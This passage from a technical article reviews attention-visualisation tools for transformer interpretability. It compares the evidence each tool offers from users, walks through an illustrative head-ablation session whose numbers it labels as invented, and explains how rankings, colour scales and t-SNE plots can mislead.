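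Such lists can also contain closely related heads. One list of eight heads for this model includes heads 56, 57, 61 and 63 of layer 76. In Llama 3.3 70B, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, so if the numbering starts at zero, these four are in the same group. Showing one head per group first could make the list more varied.

### Evidence from users

The table covers the tools whose papers describe worked examples or contact with users.

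| Tool | Models in the paper | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| BertViz | BERT, GPT-2 | Three worked examples |
| Dodrio | BERT, DistilBERT | Worked examples; a user study was still planned |
| Attention Flows | BERT-base, before and after fine-tuning | Worked examples and user feedback |
| AttentionViz | BERT, GPT-2 small, two vision transformers | Worked examples and two rounds of interviews |
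| LM Transparency Tool | GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 | Worked examples |
| InTraVisTo | Mistral 7B in the examples | Worked examples |

Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine-learning researchers before building AttentionViz, then showed the finished tool to two of them and two new experts. Several most valued the view of all heads. One expert doubted whether the shapes in the plots could be trusted, and another worried that showing everything would overwhelm users.

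The second interviews began with a demonstration and some of the team's own findings. They included no task with a known answer and no comparison with another tool. The interviews are useful evidence of what experts want, but they don't show that AttentionViz helps people reach correct conclusions. A stronger study would ask people to predict the results of ablations, with and without the tool.

### A session on a 1,024-head model

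Browsing is most useful when it produces a claim that an ablation can test. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a shift in research from treating attention pictures as explanations to intervening on heads. Suppose a user wants to know how Llama 3.1 8B repeats a surname that appeared earlier, as in "Marie Curie and Marie". The numbers in this example are invented.

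1. Sort the heads by effect. The user scores all 1,024 heads by attribution patching on 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the surname, then checks the top 40 by ablation. A 32 × 32 grid shows the results on one colour scale.
2. Open one group. Clustering the 40 heads by attention pattern gives a group of six that attend to the earlier surname. The user notes their layers and key-value groups.
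3. Read several texts per head. For each head, the user reads four texts on which it is most active, four on which it is moderately active and four chosen at random. This makes 72 patterns in all.
4. Write down a prediction. The user expects the six heads to copy surnames. Removing them together should lower the right word's log-probability by at least 0.5 nats for repeated surnames, and by less than 0.1 for other prompts.
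5. Test it by ablation. The test uses new prompts and compares the six heads with random heads from the same layers.

| New prompts | Predicted drop | Drop without the six heads | Drop without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surname | At least 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Repeated ordinary word | Below 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| No repetition | Below 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The label "surname head" is wrong because these heads matter almost as much for other repeated words as they do for surnames. Without a written prediction, a researcher could easily count the first row as a success and overlook the second. The new label, "repetition", came from these results, so it needs to be tested on different prompts.

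Sorting shortens the search more when the signal is concentrated in a few heads. *RECAP* (2026) mapped how much each head contributes to vision-language models' attention back to an image. In every model tested, the top ten heads carried at least 53% of this attention but made up at most 4% of all heads. Effects on a prediction may be spread across more heads. Redundant heads can also rank near the bottom, so the user should open some low-ranked heads whose patterns resemble those of the selected group.

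### How displays mislead, and what helps

Striking heads are rarely typical. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026), a study of image models, mainly shows Head 0 because its patterns looked compact and easy to interpret. The paper states this reason and says that its method works with other heads, but a reader who saw only the pictures might think most heads look this clear. Rankings have the same problem, because even if 1,024 heads differed only by random noise, the highest score would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

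Selecting the most active texts has a similar effect. The viewer that He and colleagues built for their small attention units shows the 16 strongest activations from a search of 100 million. Suppose a head copies names in one text out of 1,000. A dataset of 100,000 texts would contain about 100 examples, enough to fill all 16 places and make the head look as if it only copies names. A tool can guard against this by showing random heads and random texts next to the top ones.

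Colour scales can make weak attention look strong. If one head's largest weight is 0.9 and another's is 0.02, scaling each map to its own maximum gives both weights the same dark colour. Vig and Belinkov use different scales in their heat maps for different parts of speech, and say so in the captions. A shared scale is a better default for comparing heads, although it can leave a map almost blank when attention is widely spread. Printing each map's largest weight lets users switch to separate scales and still see how much the heads' largest weights differ.

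AttentionViz also lets users hide the first token and rescales the other weights. This reveals patterns that the attention sink had obscured, but it also magnifies heads that are nearly idle. The tool should keep the hidden share of attention on screen and could fade the remaining lines in proportion.

A t-SNE plot distorts the distances between the original vectors. Yeh and colleagues report correlations that use cosine distance between the vectors, so they don't measure this distortion. AttentionViz draws lines for each token's two largest attention weights, which users can compare with the positions of the points as a partial check. A tool could also list a point's nearest neighbours in the original space and show how the plot changes with another random start.

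One prompt can't establish a head's role. If a head does something distinctive on 5% of texts, a user who checks one random text has a 95% chance of missing it. That chance falls to 36% with 20 texts and 5% with 60. A tool can require examples from several kinds of text before it saves a label, and store the share of texts on which the label fits. It should also accept "unknown" as a label. According to He and colleagues, attempts to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads failed in a 2024 study by Krzyzanowski and colleagues.
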